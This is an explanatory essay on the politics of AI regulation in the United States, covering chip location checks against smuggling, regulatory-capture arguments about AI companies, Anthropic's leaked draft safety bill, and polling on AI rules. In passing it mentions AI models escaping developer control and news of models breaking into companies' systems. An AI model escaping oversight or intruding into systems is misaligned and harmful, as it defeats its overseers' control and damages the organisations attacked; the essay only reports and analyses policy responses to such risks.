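Graylin and Rosenwasser disagree here too and call the chip controls "a cautionary tale, not a template". In three years of restrictions, they write, Chinese laboratories caught up with American ones. Beijing even discouraged its laboratories from buying Nvidia's H200 after Washington allowed some sales, although Chinese companies had nothing as good. But no one knows how fast those laboratories would have moved with all the chips they wanted. Moonshot's shortage of computing capacity in July suggests that Chinese laboratories still needed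 more chips.

Smuggling is a more practical problem, because a chip sold legally to a buyer in Malaysia can end up in China. In May 2025 Republican Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas introduced the Chip Security Act, which would bar companies from exporting advanced chips that lack a way to verify their location. In July the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that the government explore the idea.

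One method relies on the speed of light:

1. A server at a known place, say Singapore, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the answer back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the answer took.

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If the chip's answer arrives within four thousandths of a second, the signal has covered at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of Singapore and cannot be in China. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but can't make it seem nearer.

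Nvidia objected in August 2025, days after China's internet regulator had summoned it to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. In a blog post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, its chief security officer, David Reber, cited Clipper as a lesson in the dangers of building government access into hardware. He argued that any such mechanism gives hackers a target and destroys customers' trust. Nvidia also wanted to keep selling chips in China, where buyers had just been warned about such mechanisms.

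A location check threatens privacy less than key escrow did. A thief who stole Clipper's keys could have listened to private conversations. A location check shows the authorities roughly where a chip is, but not what work it is doing. If someone extracted a chip's secret key, a computer in Singapore could answer for a chip in Shenzhen, which would defeat the check for that chip but would not expose anybody's data. The check would also mostly affect companies with data centres, which have less reason to hide their address than a private person has to hide a telephone call.

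Nvidia weakened the comparison in December 2025, when it announced optional software that lets customers track where their chips are. It evidently doesn't think measuring location is dangerous in itself, so its remaining objection is to a government requirement that the owner can't refuse.

That objection is stronger against the measures that might follow. A smuggler can disconnect a chip from the internet or block the server's queries. The authorities would then know only that the chip had stopped responding, and they can't easily inspect a building in China. The authorities would soon want chips that stop working unless regularly reauthorized. In May 2025, Bill Foster, a Democratic representative from Illinois and a former physicist, was already planning a bill to keep unlicensed chips from starting up. Such a mechanism would be a kill switch, and anyone who stole control of it could disable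 chips in hospitals and banks as well as smuggled ones.

The 1990s give some reason to worry about this progression, because the agencies behind the voluntary Clipper chip had privately concluded that only a compulsory scheme would work. Congress could require location checks and forbid remote shutdown in the same law. Foreign buyers would still have to trust a later Congress to keep the ban, and some would probably buy Chinese chips instead once those were good enough.

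## Who gains from AI rules

When Nvidia compared location checks to the Clipper chip, it made an argument about security and trust that also protected its sales in China. Economists model this mixture of principle and profit as "bootleggers and Baptists", a term coined by Bruce Yandle. Since 2023, opponents of AI rules have used the model to explain why AI companies ask for regulation.

### How the alliance works

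In 1976 Yandle joined a government council that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach the regulators some economics. He recalls in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that many of them already knew plenty. He was more surprised that companies didn't always oppose costly rules, and that some were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of them.

His explanation drew on the laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for them on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because their legal competitors had to shut for a day. Yandle filled in the details sixteen years later in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, and the alliance works roughly like this:

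1. Moral advocates persuade the public that a rule would do good, which gives politicians a respectable reason to vote for it.
2. People who expect to profit from the rule spend some of that profit on helping the politicians, usually out of sight.
3. The beneficiaries attend to the details. Bootleggers liked a ban on Sunday sales, but a ban on Sunday drinking would have cost them their customers.
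4. Once the law is in force, the moral advocates watch for violations, which saves the beneficiaries the trouble. Both groups resist repeal.

Nobody has to conspire. The Baptists may never meet a bootlegger, and may be entirely right about the harm.

Yandle's best example is the Clean Air Act of 1977, which made every new coal-fired power station install expensive scrubbers to clean its smoke, even if it burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated. So did eastern producers of high-sulphur coal, because a power company that had to buy a scrubber anyway had less reason to pay for cleaner coal from the West. A limit on emissions would have let each power station choose the cheapest way to comply. Yandle therefore treats certain clauses as warning signs, such as those that prescribe one technology or are stricter for newcomers than for existing firms.

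The model builds on a theory that the economist George Stigler published in 1971. He argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". If a rule costs 300 million people a dollar each and earns one company $300 million, the company has good reason to hire lobbyists, while hardly anyone else has enough reason to fight it. People now call this regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in that article.

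Stigler's theory helps predict which interest group will win, but it doesn't explain why politicians spend so much time on moral arguments. Yandle answers that neither the arguments nor the money would be enough alone. He also accepts a correction by the economist Sam Peltzman, who showed that regulators must balance several groups and so serve at least part of the public. ProMarket, published by a University of Chicago centre named after Stigler, puts overclaiming first among the weaknesses of his 1971 article.

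### The licence that Altman asked for

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that the United States should consider creating an agency to license powerful AI systems and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. Marc Andreessen replied the next month in an essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He compared people who sincerely feared AI to the Baptists who supported Prohibition, and chief executives who wanted a government-approved cartel, protected from start-ups and open-source software, to the bootleggers who profited from it. He expected the bootleggers to win, as he thought the big banks had after the 2008 financial crisis.

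Yandle reached a similar view of Altman in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*. He allowed that Altman's appeal might be altruistic but thought OpenAI could gain by helping to set standards for everyone else. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also endorsed licences and compared them to a driving test. Yandle also worried that "sandboxes", in which companies try out new products alongside regulators, might let each company learn what its competitors were developing.

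The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues against safety rules without doubting the sincerity of safety advocates. It says competition gives the leading companies a motive to seek protection. Five or six of them have taken turns in the lead, about ten more are close behind, and the price of a given quality of AI fell by roughly 80% after 2023. Officials also depend on these companies for technical knowledge, while people who have yet to start companies have no lobbyists.

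R Street would rely instead on private bodies such as insurers and rating agencies, which it expects to compete for a reputation for honesty. Rating agencies are a weak example, because before 2008 banks paid them to rate mortgage securities, and they gave top marks to many that later failed. Private examiners can come under the influence of the companies they examine, just as public ones can.

OpenAI's actions after the hearing don't fit the cartel story very well. Altman had told the senators that he didn't want to slow down small start-ups or open-source projects. A month later, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to keep its general-purpose models out of the "high risk" category in Europe's AI law. OpenAI later opposed California's SB 1047. A company that wanted regulation to keep out competitors would probably have tried harder to get it.

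Executives also risk little by publicly supporting regulation in general when they expect Congress to do nothing. By September 2026 several AI chiefs were asking for rules again, and their warnings met "political intransigence in Washington", according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). A company's statements about a particular clause that might pass are much better evidence of what it wants.

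### Companies that profit from weak rules

Andreessen's position also fits the model. His venture capital firm invests in start-ups and would lose money if strict rules held them back. He has principled allies in libertarians who distrust licences and decentralists who want open models. These allies make an argument about freedom, and the industry provides the money, including for election campaigns.

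The economist Susan Dudley, who worked on regulation in several administrations, applied Yandle's idea to deregulation in *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018). She found the alliance everywhere, but the winning moral argument can change sharply with the administration. Under Trump, the winning argument for lighter AI rules has been the race with China.

Preemption has principled supporters, but it also has self-interested ones, the companies that would no longer have to obey state laws. OpenAI's proposed federal framework of June 2026 would both regulate the company and displace state rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says the framework sets out preemption "far more fully" than the methods for measuring danger, the thresholds or the bodies that would assess models. If Congress enacted the parts that were ready, OpenAI would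 get relief from state rules immediately, while the public would have to wait for the safety rules.

Supporters of federal preemption also accuse their opponents of regulatory capture. An early draft of Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, quoted in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, blamed the laws on people pursuing a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy". It described SB 53, California's law on frontier models, as resting on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophe. The order would have freed large AI companies from such laws, so the suspicion of capture applies to its supporters too.

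Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can also use safety work to hold off binding rules. They borrow the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between using technology to avoid an existing law and using it to influence the next one. In 2003, Wu described how the designers of file-sharing networks tried to put their networks beyond the reach of copyright law.

Yew and Judge include encryption among their examples of avoidance. When Meta encrypts messages so that it can't read them, its users gain privacy and the company saves the expense of answering police requests. Google told European officials that tools for protecting privacy would make it harder to give regulators direct access to data. The tools may work as advertised, and Yew and Judge do not deny it.

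A company trying to influence future laws can point out that safety research is immature. OpenAI said in 2023 that methods for measuring AI risk were still "nascent" and that governments should help develop them. In its response to SB 1047, Anthropic called the youth of this science a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge think such arguments steer officials towards voluntary standards that the industry controls.

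The argument may also have been correct, since a law that locked in the tests of 2024 would have become outdated. But the companies know the most about when the science is ready, and they save money until it is. A legislature can avoid this problem by requiring tests now and letting a regulator update the methods.

Voluntary standards suit companies that prefer weak rules, because such standards look like action but carry no penalty. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reports that Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a set of them in late September 2026. The safety concern behind these standards was real, but a company that ignored them would have broken no law.

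### What a fixed cost does to a small company

The usual argument that regulation helps big companies depends on simple arithmetic. Suppose a law makes each AI developer write a safety plan, test its models and hire an auditor, at a cost of $5 million a year whatever the developer's size. That figure and the four companies below are invented. The table shows the cost as a share of each company's annual revenue under three versions of the law.

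| Developer | Law covers everyone | Law covers revenue above $500 million | Law covers models above a compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion in revenue, trains a frontier model | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| $10 billion in revenue, trains only small models | 0.05% | 0.05% | Nothing |
| $20 million in revenue, trains a frontier model | 25% | Nothing | 25% |
| $20 million in revenue, trains only small models | 25% | Nothing | Nothing |

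If the law covers everyone, its burden relative to revenue is 500 times as heavy for a small developer as for a giant. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) describes two real examples of this effect that Peltzman gives. Large drug companies can afford the trials that the Food and Drug Administration requires far more easily than small innovators can, and the banking reforms of 2010 made many smaller banks leave the business. Peltzman thinks rules like these can still do more good than harm.

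A revenue threshold removes the burden from both small developers, but it also exempts the one training a frontier model, which could be just as dangerous as the giant's. A compute threshold, which counts the arithmetic operations used in training, covers that developer and exempts the rich company that trains only small models, so it probably targets the danger better. The 25% burden also looks worse than it is, because a start-up that trains a frontier model must have raised a lot of money. If investors have given it $1 billion, $5 million is half a percent of that.

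Each threshold has a drawback. A company owes 1% of its revenue once that revenue reaches $500 million, so a few might try to stay just below the line, though 1% is unlikely to stop many from growing. Compute thresholds go out of date as better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation, so a dangerous model may fall below the line.

Neither threshold protects companies from delay. A well-funded start-up could afford $5 million and still fail if it had to wait six months for a licence while its competitors sold their products. The thresholds also don't determine who writes the tests. If the largest developers write them around their own methods, a newcomer at the frontier has to copy those methods or argue with its competitors that its own are as good. Cautious customers may also ask for the same certificates from small developers that the law exempts.

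If ten states each required separate paperwork costing $1 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a company with $20 million would spend half. Preempting the state requirements with a single national rule would then help small companies most. But the state laws on frontier models mainly bind the largest developers, so preempting those laws would benefit those developers and save most small companies nothing.

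### Four questions to ask about a bill

Yandle's warning signs and the arithmetic suggest four questions that a legislator could put to any AI bill:

- Who drafted the text, and did anyone else see it before it reached Congress?
- Whom does it exempt, and does it treat existing companies or models more gently than new ones?
- Can a newcomer still enter the market at a price and within a time that it can afford?
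- Would a company that supports the rule still support it if it bound nobody else?

Suppose a safety test takes a month, and a developer would lose $100 million in sales if it waited alone but nothing if its rivals had to wait too. A developer that cares only about profit will refuse to wait alone. One that sincerely wants everyone to be careful might also refuse, because its customers would move to a less careful rival. Both would support a rule that bound the whole industry. A company's refusal to wait alone is therefore weak evidence of its motives, though accepting a real loss alone is good evidence that it is sincere.

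None of these questions can show that a rule is bad. Yandle notes that drug makers with approved products benefit when consumer groups defend cautious drug approval, but that doesn't make untested drugs safe. Nor does an AI company's hatred of a bill make the bill wise. If a rule prevents a serious harm at a reasonable cost, legislators can pass it even if somebody profits. They should still look for a version that protects people equally well and incumbents less, such as one that sets the result a developer must achieve and leaves the method open.

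The model can also be hard to disprove, because critics can say that a company supports a rule to hurt its rivals or opposes it to protect its profits. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills on frontier AI failed, while modest ones that mirrored what the industry already did became law. Capture would produce that result, but so would ordinary compromise among legislators who needed votes. Telling the two apart requires finding out who asked for which wording in the bills.

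### Anthropic's bill

Anthropic is a good test because it asks for regulation more often than its competitors do, and many critics suspect its motives. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic wrote that the law would "formalize practices" that it and many other leading developers already followed, such as publishing how they assess their models. A law like that requires little change from Anthropic and more from a less careful rival, which is what a bootlegger would want. But Anthropic published this information before any law required it, and SB 53 exempts smaller companies, which makes it a poor tool for keeping start-ups out.

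In June 2026 Anthropic told Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*, 2026). In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices (Reuters, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, 2026). The draft made the company seem somewhat less committed to rigorous regulation.

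*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out the bill's terms. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The thresholds for casualties and damage would be much the same as in the June House draft. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators would check developers' work, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The bill would override state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting.

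Safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's draft bill. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it with the FRONTIER Act. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves instead of needing a federal licence, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. A court considering whether to block a model would have to weigh the harm a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft didn't require it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim also says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security and on models that escape.

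Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, defended the draft in a statement. He said that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse, and that the thresholds came from California law. He compared the court procedure to the one for urgent dangers in workplaces. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that under workplace law a judge can issue a temporary order without notifying the company. He wants the government to be able to stop a dangerous model first and argue in court afterwards, because some AI accidents can't be undone.

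After the June export order, Anthropic had a fair reason to want a judge involved. But involving a judge protects a developer from justified orders as well as hasty ones, and Anthropic gave that protection a lot of weight in its draft.

The four questions give an unexpected answer here. Anthropic's own staff wrote the text, and outsiders saw it only because it leaked. Yet the draft would have done little to keep newcomers out, because it didn't create a licensing requirement and evaluators who certify themselves are cheap to hire. Anthropic stood to gain mainly by becoming harder to shut down, and it would have gained this even if the bill had covered no other company. A company's willingness to be bound alone is reassuring only if the clause burdens the company rather than protecting it.

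Critics on the right usually accuse Anthropic of seeking harsh rules to hurt its rivals. The draft better fits the opposite account, that a company with a sincere reputation for safety is asking for weaker rules than those in the leading bill. Other parts of Anthropic's programme do fit the critics' accusation. Newsweek reports that Dario Amodei wants tighter chip export controls and a crackdown on distillation, both of which would hold back Chinese competitors. But someone who feared a Chinese lead for purely unselfish reasons would ask for the same things.

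After the backlash, Anthropic promised to rewrite the preemption clause. Amodei said in December that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that he hadn't read it himself, and that his team had gone further than intended (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, 2026). His account may well be true, but it is a weak defence, because it still means that congressional offices with few technical staff asked an AI company for help and were given a draft law.

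### Massie's charge

On 30 November Amodei published five principles for AI legislation and warned that the big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves (Stanton 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). In the conservative magazine *National Review*, Terry (2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*) objected that Amodei was once more asking the government to impose his own proposals on every frontier company.

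Amodei then wrote on X that the next few months would be "an intense time for AI legislation" and that he would campaign for strong guardrails at the state and federal levels. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican representative from Kentucky, replied that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass those laws. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote in the exchange, which Newsweek reported.

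Massie was right about the drafting, as the October leak had shown. His claim that Congress was obedient was less convincing, because it had passed neither Anthropic's draft nor the moratorium on state laws that much of the industry wanted. But companies that prefer no federal rules had got what they wanted, since Congress had passed none.

His remedy was a president and cabinet secretaries willing to break the "doom loop". That would not remove the industry's influence, because executives can lobby a president too and would have fewer people to persuade. Two months earlier, the sitting president had signed the voluntary standards with them. Congress could better address the problem Massie describes by hiring its own technical staff and publishing the drafts that companies send it. When outsiders read Anthropic's bill, the company promised within days to change it.

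## What polls and elections show

Most voters want AI rules. Massie thought donors decide what Congress does about AI, but members also need votes. It is less clear what voters would give up to get AI rules, or how many would choose a candidate because of them.

### The pace of development

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, two weeks after Trump called the fear of AI a hoax. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast in the United States and 8% too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was too fast, as did 54% of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that another 27% of adults answered "about right".

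Other polls also found that "too fast" is the most common answer, but the share varies. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) put it at half of voters in September, while YouGov (2026) found 71% of Americans in May. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found 63% in February, and only 2% who thought AI was advancing too slowly. Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did. Almost everyone in the AP poll picked one of the three speeds, so some of the 8% who chose "too slow" may not have held that view firmly.

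Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), part of the University of Pennsylvania, asked 1,320 people in June and July whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI. Overall, 68% said too little, including 80% of Democrats, 61% of independents and 58% of Republicans, while 8% said too much. The results were almost the same in February and March, when 65% said too little and 8% too much.

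### How the choice changes the answer

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 91% of Americans want guardrails on AI, with 74% calling them very important and 17% somewhat important. Quinnipiac had polled 1,202 adults a few days earlier, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). But the question didn't specify any guardrails, so the 91% could include both people content with voluntary standards and people who want binding rules, such as Bernie Sanders.

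Poll questions are more useful when they name a rule or make people choose between two. The AI Policy Institute, which favours stronger oversight, put several such choices to 1,007 likely voters in June and published the results in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll that asked registered voters to weigh caution against the race with China.

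| What the pollster offered | In favour | Against | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails of some kind | 91% | 7% | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 |
| Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 86% | 9% | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 |
| Mandatory safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 |
| Required instead of voluntary review of the most capable models | 65% | 22% | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 |
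| A temporary ban on more powerful AI, instead of no regulation | 63% | 17% | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 |
| The same ban, instead of mandatory standards | 21% | 66% | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 |
| Careful development, instead of rapid development to stay ahead of China | About 80% | About 20% | Balara, December 2025 |

Support for a ban falls from 63% to 21% when the alternative changes from no regulation to mandatory standards. Most people who choose a ban over no regulation evidently do so because they dislike having no rules. That should worry the tech right, because if Congress ever had to choose between the two, more voters would want the ban. The preference has also grown since January 2025, when the institute found that a ban beat no regulation by only 48% to 18%, according to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*.

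These numbers are less encouraging for Sanders and Greg Casar than they seem, because a standards bill would draw away most of the ban's support. When Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of development, 47% of people wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a report on another September poll, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

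More people support a ban when it comes with conditions. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on an October study in which just over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. Some of that difference probably comes from the question format, because people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them.

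The institute's wording also favored its side in places. Its description of mandatory standards mentioned preventing bioweapons and AI that evades human control, while its "no regulation" option, which few people would pick, put all responsibility for illegal activity on users. But the institute asked about federal oversight in eight different ways, and support never fell below 59%. The lowest figure was for national-security testing of the most capable models, which is closer to a real bill than "guardrails" is.

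Differences between groups deserve more caution than the totals. In the institute's poll, the share more concerned than excited about AI rose from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those over 64. But in the AP poll, people under 30 were more worried about the pace of development than people over 60. The two polls used different questions and different kinds of samples. For the AP poll, NORC used a panel recruited by random sampling. The institute used people who had signed up for online surveys, and panels of that kind tend to be least reliable for young adults.

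### What people would give up

Opponents of AI rules usually argue that the rules would let China win, so pollsters ought to ask whether people would accept a rule even if it had that effect. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69% agreed that staying ahead of China was important and 81% put safety before innovation. Claims Journal noted that it was unclear how the same people would rank safety against beating China. In the AP poll, about eight in ten adults called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, but they did not have to choose between the two.

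The Fox News question forced a choice, and careful development won easily. But the question didn't mention any drawback to caution, so a voter could choose careful development and assume that America would stay ahead anyway. A harder question would be whether voters support a rule that delays American models by six months while Chinese laboratories carry on.

People seem to keep supporting AI regulation after hearing the arguments against it. In August 2025, researchers at the University of Maryland found that Americans were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured five proposals then before Congress (CISSM, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In May 2026, Fox News found that nearly eight in ten voters thought federal action on AI rules was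 extremely or very urgent.

Measured support for preemption depends on how the answers are grouped. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 16% of respondents would bar states outright from regulating AI, 20% would let states make their own rules indefinitely, and 50% would let them do so until Congress passes a law. The institute combines the last two groups and concludes that 70% want states to keep some authority. One could as easily combine the 16% and the 50% and conclude that 66% would accept federal rules in place of state ones once Congress had written some. The 50% would probably reject a moratorium without federal rules but might accept a bargain like the House draft of June 2026, depending on how strong they thought its federal rules were.

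### Ideology and party

A conjoint experiment measures how people trade one goal against another. Researchers describe two imaginary policies with randomly chosen features and ask which one a person prefers. After thousands of choices, they can estimate how much each feature adds to a policy's chance of being chosen, because randomisation evens out the other features.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used this method with 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 in the United States. Each proposal prioritized either safety or innovation, relied on either government or the companies themselves, and worked either nationally or internationally. Respondents picked safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones, or roughly 56% of the time against 44%. The effect of the other two features was about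 a quarter as large.

Those percentages include pairs in which both proposals had the same priority, so safety could not decide the choice. If half the pairs were like that, the safety-first proposal won about 62% of the pairs with different priorities (half of 50% plus half of 62% makes 56%). This is a clear preference but well short of Quinnipiac's 81%. Evidently, people who say that safety comes first will sometimes give it up for something else they want.

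The American respondents strongly preferred safety and preferred government authority to self-regulation. They had no clear preference between national and international rules, so the results offer little support to either Sanders, who wants a treaty, or Bannon. On workplace proposals, respondents across the seven countries had no clear preference for government over companies, which does not help unions that want laws on how employers use AI.

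Lundgren and Tallberg found that left-right ideology affected neither support for regulation nor the kind of regulation people preferred. Their views depended on whether they thought AI was risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally. By contrast, a German study, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025), found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment, as well as on whether people thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate. It analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people from June 2023.

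The two studies measured politics differently. Lundgren and Tallberg used ideology, which means different things in China, India and the United States, and tested its effect across all seven countries pooled together, which could hide a gap in one country. Cremaschi and colleagues used the party people intended to vote for, sorted into left, right and "other", which included non-voters. Their method maps which answers go together, and they built it so that politics could influence attitudes to AI but not the reverse, so it cannot show that political alignment caused anyone's opinion. Both results could easily be true if people's views on AI depend little on their general ideology but more on the party they support.

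The American evidence fits that reading fairly well. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and 64% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans wanted a formal review before release. The widest gap was on export controls, which 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported. The parties differ more over how serious the risks are. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a September poll, reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought the risks very serious.

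That difference may be growing. At the start of June, YouGov found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 5 points. By late September the gap in the AP poll was 22 points. Trump's "hoax" post came between the two polls and may have influenced some Republicans, though the polls also used different samples and wording. Over a longer period, most of the change has been among liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals with that worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

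Republicans also seem to judge an agency partly by who runs it. In January 2025, 48% of them wanted Congress to give legal authority to the AI Safety Institute, which Biden's administration had created. Trump's administration later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in June 2026, 66% of Republicans wanted Congress to authorise this federal testing office. Concern about AI had also grown, so the change of management may explain only part of the increase. An experiment could separate the two effects by telling a random half of respondents that Trump, or the Democrats, supported the office. The proposals in the conjoint study carried no party labels, so its results describe opinion before a campaign links the proposals to a party.

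### What moves people to act

Wanting a rule is a long way from working for it. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British research group, published a randomised trial with 3,467 adults in Britain. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act. On an index that ran up to 100, the scores were:

- Environmental harm: 100
- Job losses: 58
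- Damage to human relationships: 38
- Human extinction: 14

By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. The index compares messages with each other, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act on extinction. Americans might also respond differently in the autumn of 2026, after months of news about models breaking into companies' systems. Still, the ranking is a problem for safety advocates, because the topics that moved people most were the ones least connected to testing frontier models.

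In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% of Americans said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Tests for whether a model can help someone build a weapon or attack a bank address the more common fear, and examiners can run them alongside tests for loss of control.

People's actions outside surveys fit the British ranking. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. A petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures, and the project did not go ahead. Signing a petition is easier than marching, but by the spring more than 800 local groups in 49 US states were also organising against data centres. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who would oppose a data centre in their own community rose from 65% in March to 72% in September.

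Even this opposition depends on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute found that 57% of voters would ban data centres locally if the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules. That share fell to 38% when the alternative came with rules on safety, security, transparency and jobs. None of these rules would have lowered electricity bills, so some respondents may simply have liked the idea of someone being in charge. Such rules might do less to satisfy people who live near a real site.

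### Whether AI decides votes

A policy can have the support of a large majority but low salience, meaning that it has little effect on how people vote. *Time* and CNN's 1994 poll on the Clipper chip probably measured opinion of this kind, since few respondents can have thought much about the chip before they were polled. Even a policy that people care about can fail in Congress. In 2013, after the Sandy Hook school shooting, about nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers, roughly the share that now wants AI guardrails. A Senate bill to extend the checks failed because it got 54 votes and needed 60.

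The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion with government decisions on nearly 1,800 policy questions. After accounting for the views of the rich and of organised interests, they found that the wishes of average citizens had almost no independent effect on policy. Critics reply that average and rich citizens agree on most questions, which makes their influence hard to separate. On AI, their views differ somewhat. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, high education and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did.

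Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), published on 29 September, reports in its headline that 71% of registered voters prefer candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. This does not show that AI had become a voting issue, because voters can prefer such a candidate and still choose the other one for reasons they care about more. The AI Policy Institute's finding that 74% expect AI to become a more important political issue is no better as a measure, because people were predicting the issue's importance in general, not ranking it among their own priorities.

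A better test is the same Quinnipiac poll's question about which party voters wanted to control the House. On 10 September, before Dario Amodei called for a slowdown and Trump dismissed the danger, Democrats led by 49% to 38%. By 29 September, after more than two weeks of alarm about AI, they led by 51% to 39%. That one-point increase in the lead is too small to distinguish from chance. The alarm may have moved a few voters in each direction, or made some keener to vote, but it didn't transform the election.

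Democrats also led by 13 points on handling AI, 42% to 29%, almost the same as their lead in the House race. Most of that lead probably reflects what voters thought of the parties in general. More people named neither party on AI than on any other issue. On AI, 13% volunteered that there was no difference and 16% gave no opinion, compared with a combined 9% on immigration.

The AP poll of the same week found almost no Democratic advantage on AI, with 23% of adults trusting the Democrats more, 21% trusting the Republicans more and 39% trusting neither. Quinnipiac polled registered voters, while the AP polled all adults. But the AP also reported "neither" and "both" as separate answers, whereas Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when people volunteered it. Many of the voters behind Quinnipiac's 13-point Democratic lead may therefore have been naming the party they distrusted less. Only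 about half of each party's supporters told the AP that their party would handle AI better.

The Democrats' victory in November was therefore not a mandate for any particular AI law. AI may have mattered more in places where a local race was in effect a vote on a data centre. In Doña Ana County, New Mexico, Daisy Maldonado ran for local office with Sanders's endorsement and campaigned against a $165 billion project. A national poll could miss a large effect in a county like that.

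### The AI super PACs

Both sides of the AI debate spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, which wants light national rules, says it has raised $140 million. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First Action to support candidates who favour AI safeguards, and Anthropic gave it $20 million. These sums put safety advocates at a disadvantage of about seven to one, though both groups could raise more.

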